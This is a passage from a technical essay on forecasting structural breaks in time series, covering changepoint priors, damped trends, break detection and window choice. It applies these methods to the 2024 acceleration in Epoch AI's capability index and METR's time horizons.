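The warning can fail when the history contains one large break, because *S* counts all the candidates, including those where the slope hardly changed. On the invented index, suppose Prophet has 12 candidates and assigns the whole change of 7 to the right one. Then $\bar\delta$ is 7/12, or about 0.58. In the simulated future, the slope changes in 71% of quarters, by about 0.6 points a year on average, and each change has about a 1 in 160,000 chance of reaching 7. Over a year, the simulated slope drifts with a standard deviation of 1.4 points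 a year, but the standard deviation would have to be 3.4 to match the mean squared change in the real history. The simulation replaces one sharp break with many small changes, which makes the interval much too narrow.

Prophet's default settings cause a separate problem by forcing the fitted trend to be a straight line over the last fifth of the data. Facebook's *Trend Changepoints* explains that Prophet places 25 candidate changepoints evenly over the first 80% of the series and none after that, to leave enough data for projecting the trend and to avoid fitting fluctuations at the end.

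With 17 readings, the last possible changepoint is the 13th reading, at the end of year three, which is also where the invented break is. If the break had come six months later, Prophet would have had to fit one line through the last five readings. Even with no penalty, the best-fitting line has a slope of 11.5 points a year, when the true rate is 15. It forecasts 146.3 for the end of year five, while the index would reach 150.5 at its new rate. In the ECI frontier, Prophet could not place a changepoint at any of the last four of the 18 records.

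Taylor and Letham show this kind of delay on Facebook data. One of their forecasts misses a trend change that occurred shortly before it, and a forecast with three more months of data detects it. The default may still be sensible for noisy series, since the standard error of such a recent slope change is large anyway. Users can change the limit, for example to 90%, and can also enter the dates of known events, such as product launches, as changepoints.

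### A trend that fades

The damped trend assumes that the slope will shrink towards zero. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, forecast *h* periods ahead with

$$\hat y(T+h) = \ell_T + \sum_{i=1}^{h} \varphi^i\, b_T$$

where $\ell_T$ is the estimated level, $b_T$ the slope per period and φ the damping parameter. With φ = 1 the forecast is a straight line, and with φ = 0 it stays at the current level. In between, each period adds less than the one before, and the forecast approaches a ceiling of $\ell_T + b_T\,\varphi/(1-\varphi)$. A φ above 1 makes the trend accelerate, which they consider dangerous in an automatic system.

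Take an index that is rising at 15 points a year, or 3.75 a quarter:

| φ per quarter | Gain after one year | After two years | After three years | Total gain ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 45 | unlimited |
| 0.98 | 14.3 | 27.4 | 39.6 | 184 |
| 0.9 | 11.6 | 19.2 | 24.2 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 15 |

Choosing a φ of 0.9 instead of 0.98 changes the forecast one year ahead by less than 3 points, but the ceilings are 150 points apart. The value of φ also depends on the length of a period, so 0.9 a quarter is equivalent to 0.66 a year. On a logarithmic scale, the ceiling is a multiple of the present value. If φ were 0.9 a quarter, a time horizon that now doubles every four months could grow to only about 108 times its present length.

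Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on 1,001 series from an earlier forecasting competition, mostly business and economic data. They chose φ and the other parameters by minimising one-step errors in the fitting period, and scored the forecasts on held-out data. The mean absolute percentage error was 8.3% with damping and 8.7% with a straight trend one step ahead, and 16.7% and 19.9% twelve steps ahead. The median errors differed much less, at 8.4% and 8.8% overall, so a good part of the gain came from avoiding very large errors.

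The gain from damping is unlikely to carry over fully to a frontier AI series. In a subsample of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. The fitted model damped only about 20% of these and did about as well as the straight trend. An older commercial system damped every series, and its forecasts fell well below the data when the trend was strong. AI records have risen persistently, so a fitted φ would probably be close to 1, which means little damping. A forecaster who wants more would have to justify it from outside the data.

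McKenzie and Gardner later offered such a justification. In *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, the trend continues each period with probability φ. Otherwise the slope restarts at a new value unrelated to the old one. A trend lasts φ/(1 − φ) periods on average, or nine quarters when φ = 0.9 per quarter. The best point forecasts under this model are exactly damped trend forecasts, even though the trend need not fade smoothly in any single future. The forecast fades because it averages over futures in which the trend has broken and futures in which it hasn't. The prediction intervals should be much wider than they would be if the trend itself faded.

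The interpretation also exposes an assumption that looks wrong for AI. The forecast fades to zero because the new slopes average zero. A frontier series cannot fall, so any new slope is zero or higher. If new slopes average *g* instead, the forecast fades towards *g*:

$$\hat y(T+h) = \ell_T + g\,h + (b_T - g)\sum_{i=1}^{h}\varphi^i$$

If the invented index is rising at 15 points a year and its slope fades towards *g* = 11.5 points a year, halfway between the index's two rates, with φ = 0.9 a quarter, it gains 14.2 points in the first year and 27.5 over two years. Damping to zero gave 11.6 and 19.2, so the forecast here depends more on the rate the slope fades towards than on whether it fades.

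### Drawing new breaks from old ones

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, estimate both how often breaks occur and what follows them. They divide the past into regimes, the stretches between breaks, each with its own parameters. They draw each regime's parameters from a common "meta distribution" and estimate its centre and spread from the regimes seen so far.

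To forecast, the model simulates many futures. In each period, the current regime continues with some probability. If it ends, the model draws new parameters from the meta distribution, and the new regime can end too. The forecast averages over these futures. At short lead times it mostly reflects the latest regime, and as the lead time grows it depends more on the meta distribution.

They applied the method to the monthly interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. The data from 1947 to 1997 supported six breaks, hence seven regimes. From December 1997 they forecast the next 60 months. Their forecasts had a root mean square error of 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole sample and 2.00 for one fitted to the last five years. Rates fell sharply after 2000. When the model excluded new breaks, the actual rate was in the outer 10% of the forecast distribution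 two thirds of the time in 2001 and 2002, compared with never when the model allowed them.

This is encouraging, but all 60 forecasts start from the same month, so they are really one test on one episode. *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* covers many more series. It finds that breaks matter for forecasting in the vast majority of cases, but that no single break model is clearly the best.

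The larger difficulty for AI is that there have been few regimes. Suppose new slopes follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, and the forecaster has no other information. After seven regimes, the 90% interval for the next slope is the average plus or minus 2.1 sample standard deviations. After two regimes, it is plus or minus 7.7. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, the interval runs from −27 to 50. The forecaster can rule out negative slopes because a frontier cannot fall, but has to set the upper limit by judging what could speed AI progress up that much.

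### How often to expect a break

The break rate is just as hard to estimate. Suppose breaks arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and a forecaster has seen one break in the 7.9 years from early 2019 to December 2026. A 90% interval for the rate runs from one break about every 150 years to one every 20 months.

Averaging over the unknown rate gives the chance of a break within the next *s* years, after *t* years of data:

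$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{t}{t+s}\right)^{k}$$

where *k* is the number of breaks seen plus 0, ½ or 1, depending on which of three common vague priors one uses for the rate. With one past break, the chance of another within a year is 11%, 16% or 21%. With two it is 21%, 26% or 30%. So a dispute over whether some bend in the series counts as a break matters about as much as the choice of prior.

Pesaran and colleagues instead count from the latest break. If the last regime has lasted *n* periods, its probability of surviving each further period has a Beta(*a* + *n*, *b* + 1) distribution. They use *a* = *b* = 0.5 for past regimes. Epoch AI dates the acceleration of its index to April 2024, 32 months before December 2026. With *n* = 32 and the same *a* and *b*, the chance of a break within the following year is 37%.

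A simpler rule, which needs no data on past breaks, is Lindy's law, that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The blogger Scott Alexander recommends it for processes one doesn't understand, and applied it to AI in his May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He argues there against the claim that AI progress must soon flatten because every exponential eventually does, and points out that forecasters of solar power and birth rates repeatedly and wrongly predicted that a trend was about to level off.

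The rule follows from assuming that one observes the trend at a random moment of its life. Let *u* be the fraction of its life that has passed, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted *t* years then has a total life of *t*/*u*, and it ends within *s* more years if *u* is greater than *t*/(*t* + *s*). The probability of that is

$$P(\text{ends within } s) = \frac{s}{t+s}$$

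which is the previous formula with *k* = 1. Alexander dates the era of scaling up AI models from 2019, seven years before he wrote, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. (The median remaining life is another seven years. The mean is infinite, because very long lives remain too probable.)

The estimate depends largely on the starting date. Alexander also mentions GPT-1, which he dates to 2017, and nine years would lower his 22% to 18%. What counts as the end of a trend matters much more. In December 2026, the chance of a break within a year is about 11% counted from early 2019 and about 27% counted from April 2024. Over two years, the figures are 20% and 43%. The 2019 date suits the question of whether AI will keep improving rapidly at all, but the 2024 date is better for forecasting whether the current slope will last. Alexander's wording supports the later date,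 since he measures from the last time the trend changed shape.

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* tests the rule on one technology, the wheeled changing huts of old seaside resorts. It gives them a lifespan of about 185 years and counts a prediction as correct if it comes within 25% of that. Predicting a total lifespan of twice the current age is correct during only about a quarter of the period. The result would be the same for anything with a finite life, because twice the age is within 25% of the total only while the age is between 37.5% and 62.5% of it. The test shows that the rule is imprecise, which the rule's own probabilities already imply. For a trend 2.7 years old, they give a 90% interval for the remaining life that runs from under two months to about 50 years.

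Other objections are stronger. The formula assumes that forecasters examine a trend at a random moment, but they pay most attention just after progress has sped up or when a slowdown seems near. Some processes also become more likely to end the longer they last. Nobody expects a person of 100 to live another 100 years, and the same may be true of a trend that depends on fast-growing spending, chips and electricity. Alexander accepts part of this. He says that understanding what drives a trend is the best way to predict its end, reserves Lindy's law for "conditions of true ignorance", and admits that he doesn't know what its assumed distribution of lifetimes would mean for AI.

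The rule also doesn't indicate whether a break will make progress faster or slower, so a forecast needs a distribution for the new slope as well as a date for the break. If both directions are equally likely, the centre of the forecast barely moves and the break rate mainly affects the width of the interval. An 11% chance of a break means about a 5.5% chance in each direction. A 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, so it hardly has to widen. With a 27% chance of a break, the chance in each direction is nearly 14%, and the interval has to cover most of the futures in which the slope changes.

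## What a sudden change of slope does to a forecast

A prior on future breaks widens the interval around a forecast, but the central forecast usually keeps following the old slope. After a break, its error depends on the size of the slope change, the time since the break and how the model weights old and new readings.

### Before the break

Suppose a forecaster at time *T* continues the current slope to a lead time *h*, and the slope then changes by *c* at some date τ along the way. The forecast misses by

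$$c\,(T + h - \tau)$$

which is the change of slope times the time since the break. No model fitted to the series alone can avoid this miss, because the readings up to *T* are the same whether or not a break follows.

When a trend is extrapolated on a logarithmic scale, a change of slope makes the forecast wrong by a factor that compounds over time. If a time horizon's doubling time shortens from six months to four, the slope rises from two doublings a year to three. A forecast made before the break will then be half the true value one year after the break and a quarter of it after two years.

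A model that described the past perfectly can still forecast badly after a break. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, consider an economic forecaster who knows the exact process that generated her data. If the mean of the series then shifts, her forecasts miss by the size of the shift, on average, until she changes her estimate of the mean. If nothing shifts, even a cruder model that leaves out relevant variables forecasts about as well as it fitted the past. They conclude that breaks explain why economic forecasts fail much more than badly specified models do.

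### How slowly a fitted line catches up

As readings accumulate after the break, the slope of a fitted line moves towards the new slope. Suppose the fitting window has length *L* and a share *f* of it lies after the break. The series is a straight line plus *c* times a hinge that is zero until the break. Least squares reproduces the straight line exactly, so we only need to find the slope it gives the hinge.

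Rescale the window to run from 0 to 1 and treat the readings as evenly and densely spaced. The hinge is max(0, *x* − (1 − *f*)). Its covariance with *x* is *f*²/4 − *f*³/6, and the variance of *x* is 1/12. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the slope change that the line has taken in:

$$f^2(3 - 2f)$$

At first, a straight line fitted to the whole window picks up little of the change in slope, because there are few new readings and the earliest of them still lie close to the old line. It picks up 3% of the change when a tenth of the window lies after the break, 16% when a quarter does and 50% when half does.

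The same regression puts the line *cLf*(1 − *f*)² below the newest reading. Adding the slope error over the lead time gives the whole miss:

$$c\,(1-f)^2\,\big[\,fL + (1 + 2f)\,h\,\big]$$

At the end of year four, the invented index has *f* = 1/4, *L* = 4 and *c* = 7 points a year. The line has taken in 16% of the change, is about 3.9 points low today and will be about 9.8 points low a year later. (With the actual 17 readings instead of a continuous record, the figures are 17%, 3.6 and 9.4.)

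The fitted line adjusts slowly to a change of slope. If the window keeps three years of data from before the change, the line's slope reflects half the change after three years of new data and 90% after about twelve. The gap between the line and the newest reading grows for the first three years, to a little over 5 points, and then starts to close.

Starting the forecast from the latest value removes the gap at the newest reading, the *fL* term in the brackets, but leaves the slope error. For the 17 readings, this cuts the year-ahead miss from 9.4 points to 5.8, but it makes the forecast depend much more on one reading. If each reading has independent noise of 1 point, the standard error of the year-ahead forecast rises from 0.64 to 1.09 points, so the mean squared error nearly triples in a series without a break. One year after a break, starting from the latest value is worthwhile if the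 slope has changed by more than about 0.8 points a year for each point of noise.

### Fast models follow noise

A forecaster who wants to correct the slope as well can fit the line to recent readings only. The cost is in the standard error of the slope, which for *n* readings at intervals of Δ is

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2}} = \frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

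Halving the window multiplies the standard error of the fitted slope by about 2.8, because there are fewer readings and they span less time. With quarterly readings and noise of 1 point, the standard error is 0.2 points a year for all 17 readings, 0.5 for the last nine, 1.3 for the last five and 5.7 for the last two. With only two readings, noise alone could easily produce or hide a slope change of 7 points a year.

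A small λ has the same effect as a short window. The final slope of the P-spline with λ = 10 is about as noisy as the slope of a line fitted to the last six readings.

The table compares four models on the invented index, each forecasting one year past its last reading. The misses are calculated without noise and assume the index keeps its new slope. The last two columns show the standard error that noise of 1 point per reading would add. The P-spline stands in for a smoothing spline, and the hinge model has its knot at the true break date, which a real forecaster would have to estimate.

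| Model | Miss, just before the break | Miss, a quarter after | Miss, a year after | Standard error, a quarter after | Standard error, a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line through all readings | 7.0 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Line through the last five | 7.0 | 6.3 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| P-spline, λ = 10 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Hinge at the true date | 7.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 1.7 |

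Just before the break, all four models give the same forecast. A quarter later, the short line and the spline still miss by 6.3 points, because one reading on the new slope barely changes their forecasts. The hinge model has no systematic error, but it estimates the new slope from that one reading, so any error in the reading is multiplied by five in the forecast. If the noise were 2 points instead of 1, the typical error a quarter after the break would be 10.8 points for the hinge model, 8.2 for the full line and 7.0 for the spline.

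A year after the break, every model except the full line does well. The short line is exactly right only because its window happens to start at the break. With a window twice as long, it would still miss by 5 points.

### Testing for a break at an unknown date

The hinge model's results suggest looking for the break first and then fitting around it. If the candidate date is fixed in advance, the test is simple. Compare the straight line's sum of squared residuals, RSS₀, with that of a line with a hinge at τ:

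$$F(\tau) = \frac{\text{RSS}_0 - \text{RSS}(\tau)}{\text{RSS}(\tau)/(n-3)}$$

With one hinge, *F* is the square of *t*, the slope change divided by its standard error. The change is significant at the 5% level if *t* is above about 2 in absolute value, or somewhat higher in short series.

Forecasters rarely choose the break date in advance, though. They notice a bend and test for a break there, which amounts to searching all the dates and reporting the best one. In 1960 Quandt made this search explicit by computing *F* at every possible date and keeping the largest value, according to the documentation for the statistics program EViews. The usual cut-off is too low for that largest value because it assumes a single date chosen in advance.

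Excluding two quarters at each end of 17 quarterly readings leaves 13 candidate dates for a change of slope. If the 13 tests were independent, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 49%. Neighbouring dates give similar results, so the true chance is lower, but it can be as high as 19%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the ratio has to exceed about 2.5 instead of 2.

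Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, derived the large-sample distributions needed to set such cut-offs. These distributions differ from the textbook ones because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there was a break. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the theory to several breaks at unknown dates and provided tests for the number of breaks. For a given number of breaks, their method picks the dates that minimise the sum of squared residuals.

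Both sets of results come from large-sample theory, but frontier series are short. As a precaution, analysts often require a minimum number of observations in each regime. With a minimum of ten, the 18 records of the ECI frontier would be too few to allow even one break. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's cut-offs perform poorly when explanatory variables are highly persistent or the noise varies in size, so they used cut-offs from simulated data instead. The same approach is practical for a short AI series. One can generate thousands of straight lines with realistic noise at the actual release dates, run the whole break search on each, and see how large the biggest *F* gets by chance.

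A valid test takes time to detect a break. In the invented index with noise of 1 point, the estimated slope change at the true break date averages 1.5 standard errors one quarter after the break, 3.0 after two quarters and 6.1 after a year. It typically passes the cut-off of 2.5 after half a year, or after a full year if the noise is 2 points.

### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues measured this delay for AI capabilities using simulated data, so they knew the models' true capabilities. In the simulations, capabilities rose steadily until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and several times as fast after it. Benchmark difficulties rose steadily throughout. The example settings had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. Each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and only scores between 5% and 95% counted.

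The detection method gets only the scores. It uses the logistic model behind the ECI to estimate the capabilities, then fits a line with one break, mainly to frontier models, and estimates the date of the break. It reports an acceleration if the slope after the break is more than a set multiple of the slope before it.

When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubled slope within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the speed-up made little difference. The method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

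The effect of noise is close to what regression theory implies. With *r* readings a year, the quantity *S* that governs the precision of a slope change is roughly *rs*³/3 at a time *s* after the break, so long as *s* is short compared with the whole window. The time needed to reach a fixed level of significance is then proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{r\,c^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

Detection should therefore take four times as long with eight times the noise. By the same formula, a fourfold speed-up should take about half as long to detect as a doubling, but the simulations did not show this. The difference may come from the detection rule, which uses the ratio of the slopes and ignores how precisely the data determine them.

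The method detects acceleration quickly, but it also raises false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the observation window. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the slope has recently doubled. Even if the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm raises that chance to only 23% at the average false-alarm rate. The chance rises to 44% at the lowest false-alarm rate and 17% at the highest.

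Two to three months is also optimistic for the real frontier. The simulation has about 60 models a year, all lying around one trend, whereas the ECI frontier has gained about five records a year since GPT-4. Two or three months typically add only one record, which isn't enough to establish a new slope.

Ho and colleagues call their method *ad hoc*. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for closer study, and suggest that sequential testing methods, which allow for repeated checks as data arrive, could reduce false alarms. Applying the method to real data, they estimate that the slope nearly doubled in 2024, but the false-alarm rate is a reason to want other evidence for that change.

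### Choosing the window

Even a forecaster who is sure that a break happened has to decide how much of the old data to keep. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that keeping some of it often gives smaller squared forecast errors than discarding it all. Readings from before the break bias the forecast but also reduce its variance, and at first the reduction in variance can outweigh the bias. Keeping more of them helps if the break is small, if few readings have arrived since, or if the series became noisier at the break.

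In this example, the invented index has noise of 2 points and its slope changes by only 4 points a year. One year after the break, a line fitted to the five readings from the break onwards has a typical year-ahead error of 3.9 points. Adding two earlier readings lowers the error to 3.2 points, while using all 17 readings raises it to 5.5. The best window includes one earlier reading if the slope changes by 7 points a year, and about five if it changes by 2.

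Those calculations assume the forecaster knows when the break came and how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore compared several practical rules on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations, with 5,000 simulations for each setting. One rule tests for a break and uses only the data after the estimated date. Another calculates the best window from the estimated date and size of the break. Cross-validation tries many starting dates and picks the one that would have forecast the last part of the sample best. Pooling takes the average of the forecasts from many windows and needs no break date.

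No rule was best in every case. Testing for a break first worked well when the break was large and affected the relationship being forecast, because the test could usually find it. Pooling without a test tended to do better when the break was small. The calculated window usually did slightly worse than dropping the data before the estimated break, because errors in the break's estimated date and size made the calculation less accurate.

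Late breaks were hard to date. When a large break came after observation 75 of 100, the estimated break date averaged observation 62. The window meant to hold only post-break data therefore included many older observations. This happened to help, because some older data is useful when the post-break sample is short.

Pooling looks like the most practical rule for a frontier series. Cross-validation would have to choose the window from very few forecasts, because the last quarter of the ECI frontier, the share that Pesaran and Timmermann set aside, is only four or five records. On the original invented index, averaging the forecasts from every window of five or more readings gives 148.1 for the end of year five, which is 5.9 points too low, compared with 9.4 for the full line. Pooling also doesn't require deciding whether or when a break occurred.

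### Correcting a forecast after recent misses

Economic forecasters have long used a simpler repair called intercept correction. If a model's latest forecast was too low, they add the shortfall to its next forecasts. For a trend line, this is the same as starting the forecast from the latest value. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, found the same limit in economic models. The correction removes the bias after a shift in the intercept, but not after a change in the trend.

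The correction also adds noise. In the models that Clements and Hendry studied, a correction held constant over the forecast period more than doubles the error variance. They suggest averaging several recent forecast errors to reduce the noise, provided the break is far enough in the past.

One test used a model of British wages, prices and unemployment estimated on data up to 1979. The economy changed in the 1980s, and the uncorrected model forecast hourly earnings too high. The figures below are approximate percentages, and the typical errors combine the reported bias and standard deviation.

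| Correction to earnings forecasts | Bias, one year ahead | Typical error, one year ahead | Bias, three years ahead | Typical error, three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| Latest miss | 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| Average of the last four misses | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 9.0 |

Adding the latest error to the forecast reduced the bias at both lead times, but three years ahead the extra variance outweighed that improvement. Adding the average of four errors instead kept most of the reduction in bias and added much less variance.

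After a change of slope, adjusting a forecast by its average miss corrects too little, because the misses are still growing. For a line fitted to the first three years of the invented index, the misses in year four average 4.4 points, but the latest is 7, so the corrected forecast would start 2.6 points too low. Fitting a line to the misses would also correct the slope, but it would bring back the noise of a short window.

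Castle and colleagues also describe a more radical correction, differencing, which in its simplest form replaces the model's long-run growth rate with the most recent change. On the invented index without noise, differencing gives the correct new slope after one quarter, but with noise of 1 point per reading, the year-ahead forecast has a standard error of 6.4 points.

They compare such corrections to insurance, because the corrections make forecasts less accurate in normal times but more accurate after a break. Whether to use one therefore depends on how likely a break is. Suppose the invented index either kept its old slope or had its slope change by 7 points a year one year ago, and the noise is 1 point. The full line gives the lowest expected squared error a year ahead if the chance of a break is below about 1.5%. Starting from the latest value is best between 1.5% and 8%, and a line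 through the last five readings is best above that. Differencing is never the best choice, and it beats the full line only if the chance of a break is above 46%. With noise of 2 points, the first two thresholds rise to about 6% and 31%, so a forecaster with noisier data needs a much stronger reason to discard the old trend.

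## The acceleration of 2024, and how much of it is measurement

The best-studied break in AI capability data came in 2024, when frontier capabilities began to improve faster. Estimates of the increase in slope range from 40% to 100% or more, and the date and form of the break are also uncertain.

### Estimates of the break

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen about 15 a year since. Ho and colleagues, working in the index's original units, found a rise from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, which is almost the same ratio. Their retrospective forecast from data up to September 2024 was too low. A line through the six overall ECI records up to OpenAI's o1-mini, released that month, is also too low. It rises 5 points a year and reaches 137 a year later, by which time GPT-5 had scored 150.

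Growth in METR's time horizons sped up too, but it is less clear by how much. Epoch finds that the slope rose by 40% in October 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 196-day figure includes the recent fast years, so comparing it with the later figures understates the acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* compares separate periods and finds growth of about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. That slightly more than doubles the slope on a logarithmic scale. Epoch's lower figure uses data up to December 2025, before METR changed its tasks, and a later break date.

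Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If reinforcement learning is the cause, the faster growth may not last, because a company can increase the computing power it spends on reinforcement learning much faster than its total computing budget only while reinforcement learning is a small share of that budget. *METR Time Horizons* therefore forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time that Faisal cites for November 2026 shows no slowdown yet.

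### One model carries most of the slow period

Epoch's data of 1 September 2026 contain 18 overall ECI records, enough to compare several trend shapes by least squares. The AIC and BIC in the table count a break's date as a parameter, and lower values are better.

| Shape | RSS | AIC | BIC | Slope in June 2026 | Forecast, 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 167 | 44.1 | 45.8 | 13.6 | 168.8 |
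| Quadratic | 90 | 34.9 | 37.6 | 20.9 | 176.9 |
| Jump in September 2024, same slope | 133 | 43.9 | 47.5 | 11.4 | 166.2 |
| Kink in February 2024 | 31 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 15.8 | 171.8 |
| Jump in September 2024 and new slope | 19 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 170.0 |

A straight line clearly fits the records badly. But most of the evidence for a slow period comes from one model, GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. The next record, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and was only 0.3 points higher. Without GPT-4, a constant slope of 14 points a year with a jump of 3.7 points in September 2024 best describes the remaining 17 records, and there is no slow period.

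Measurement error in GPT-4's score can't account for the whole acceleration. The 90% interval for that score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score were 120.8, the slope through the five records before September 2024 would be 6.9 points a year instead of 2.3, which is still only half the later rate.

It is harder to rule out that GPT-4 was ahead of the trend. Meta's LLaMA-65B, released less than three weeks before it, scored 109.7. The trend since February 2024, extended backwards, passes through 112 in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and reaches GPT-4's score eleven months later. On this view, progress was steady and OpenAI was almost a year ahead of it. Scores for older models could settle the question. Epoch's estimate of 8 points a year uses data back to December 2021, but Epoch warns that its scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

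### How firmly the data date the kink

There are no records between March 2023 and the end of February 2024, so the fit can't locate a kink inside that gap, where every date gives the same sum of squared residuals. A kink before mid-February 2024 would require the frontier to have been falling beforehand, which is impossible, so the best date is the second half of February. An *F* test at the 5% level doesn't reject dates up to about the middle of May. Epoch's April date is well within this range.

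METR's series gives similar dates. An independent analyst found that two joined line segments fit the series better than one line, as judged by the BIC. To date the kink, the analyst removed a random 20% of the record-setting models, refitted the two segments, and repeated this thousands of times. The median date was late April 2024, and half the dates fell between late February and early May. The distribution has a long early tail, with the 5th percentile at the start of 2023 and the 95th in mid-May 2024.

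The true uncertainty is probably larger. An ordinary average varies only half as much across samples that each leave out a fifth of the data as it would across fresh samples. A break date doesn't behave exactly like an average, but the test probably makes it look too certain for the same reason.

Both ranges also assume that the trend bends at a single point without jumping. Epoch AI has pointed out that real accelerations may be more gradual than the single breakpoint in Ho and colleagues' method, and an acceleration spread over 2024 would have no exact date.

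### A kink in February or a jump in September

OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, well after the range of dates for a kink. Reasoning models could still have caused the acceleration, because fitting a kink to a series that really jumped gives a date that is too early. The two segments have to meet, so the fitted line can reach the higher level after the jump only if it starts climbing before it.

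When the segments don't have to meet, the best split of the ECI records falls just before o1-mini. The line for later records starts 8 ECI points above the line for earlier ones, and this fit is better than the one with a kink by 5.7 BIC points. This is moderate evidence at best, because the BIC assumes independent errors and GPT-4 again determines the early slope.

Some of the acceleration began before the first reasoning models and did not depend on them. The top score among non-reasoning models rose 0.3 points between March 2023 and the end of February 2024, then 11 points in the following year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models averages over both periods. The release of reasoning models may have added a further jump.

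If the trend has a kink in 2024, all the extra progress comes from a faster slope, so the forecast continues at that slope, 15.8 points a year. If it has a jump, 8 points of the gain happened only once, so the forecast continues at 14.2 points a year. The two forecasts differ by less than 2 points in January 2027. By June 2029, three years after the last record in the data, they differ by 6 points, or about five months of progress.

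If new training methods bring a jump of 8 points every three years or so, they add about 2.7 points a year to the long-run trend, and a forecast based only on the slope between jumps will usually be too low. In that case, the prior on future change needs to allow for jumps in level as well as changes in slope.

### Whether the yardstick changed

A series can also bend because the way it is measured has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which compares eight curves on AI data, notes that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. To avoid this, Epoch also tested a version of each series that interpolates between records.

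Epoch changed how it calculates the ECI on 4 November 2026. According to Epoch AI (2026), a Bayesian model gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The logistic curve from capability to expected score stays the same. What is new is an explicit probability distribution for the actual score, a beta distribution around the expected score μ with standard deviation

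$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is a noise level estimated separately for each benchmark. With $\sigma_b$ = 0.1, actual scores typically differ from the expected score by 10 percentage points when μ is 50% and by 6 when it is 90%. A noisy benchmark therefore counts for less. Capabilities have a flat prior, and the fit still ignores release dates, as Epoch AI explains, so the new method does not favour a break.

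The new method keeps Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fixed at 20 points apart. They came out 413 days apart, so by definition the index rises by 17.7 points a year between them. Re-estimating the scores can only stretch or compress the rest of the scale relative to that 20-point gap. For progress before June 2024 to be equally fast, GPT-4's score would have to fall to about 107.5, far below its interval in the September data.

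The change matters more for recent progress. GPT-5.2's score rose between September and late November, increasing its lead over GPT-5 from 3.3 points to 5. Newer benchmark results may explain part of the increase, and one model isn't enough to tell whether the whole upper end of the scale has stretched. Still, a forecaster who appends the November scores to the September ones could see an acceleration that comes only from the recalculation.

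METR's new tasks had a similar effect. According to *METR Time Horizons*, version 1.1 added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones, and the measured trend became much faster. The horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from about 9 minutes to about 4. Claude Opus 4.6, 27 months later in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours. The horizon therefore doubled every 3.6 months if it started at 4 minutes, or every 4.3 months if it started at 9. The lower starting point alone makes the trend noticeably faster, but both doubling times are well below the seven months that METR first reported.

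A more basic objection is that capability has no natural unit. If each ECI point above 127 were counted as half a point, models would keep their ranking, but the frontier would rise at about 8 points a year both before and after April 2024. The ranking alone can't show which scale is right. The argument for the original scale is that all benchmarks follow the same logistic curve on it, while on the new scale every benchmark's curve would change steepness at exactly 127, which would be a strange coincidence. But this argument assumes that the logistic curve is correct, and milder rescalings would be harder to reject.

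A single index also assumes that one ranking of ability holds across all benchmarks. Most people solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles but score close to chance on GPQA questions, while many AI models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. If companies began to train more heavily in 2024 for the kinds of tasks that make up the index, such as mathematics and coding, the index would speed up more than AI ability in general.

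These objections limit what a forecaster can conclude from the break, but the break remains. Anyone who predicted the ECI, or METR's time horizons in hours, by extending the old trend line would have been wrong, whatever those units represent.

### METR's penalty error

One distortion of METR's series was an outright mistake, and it came from a penalty. For each AI model, METR meant to choose the time horizon *h* and the steepness β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Until 3 March 2026, as METR explains, its program instead chose the values that maximise

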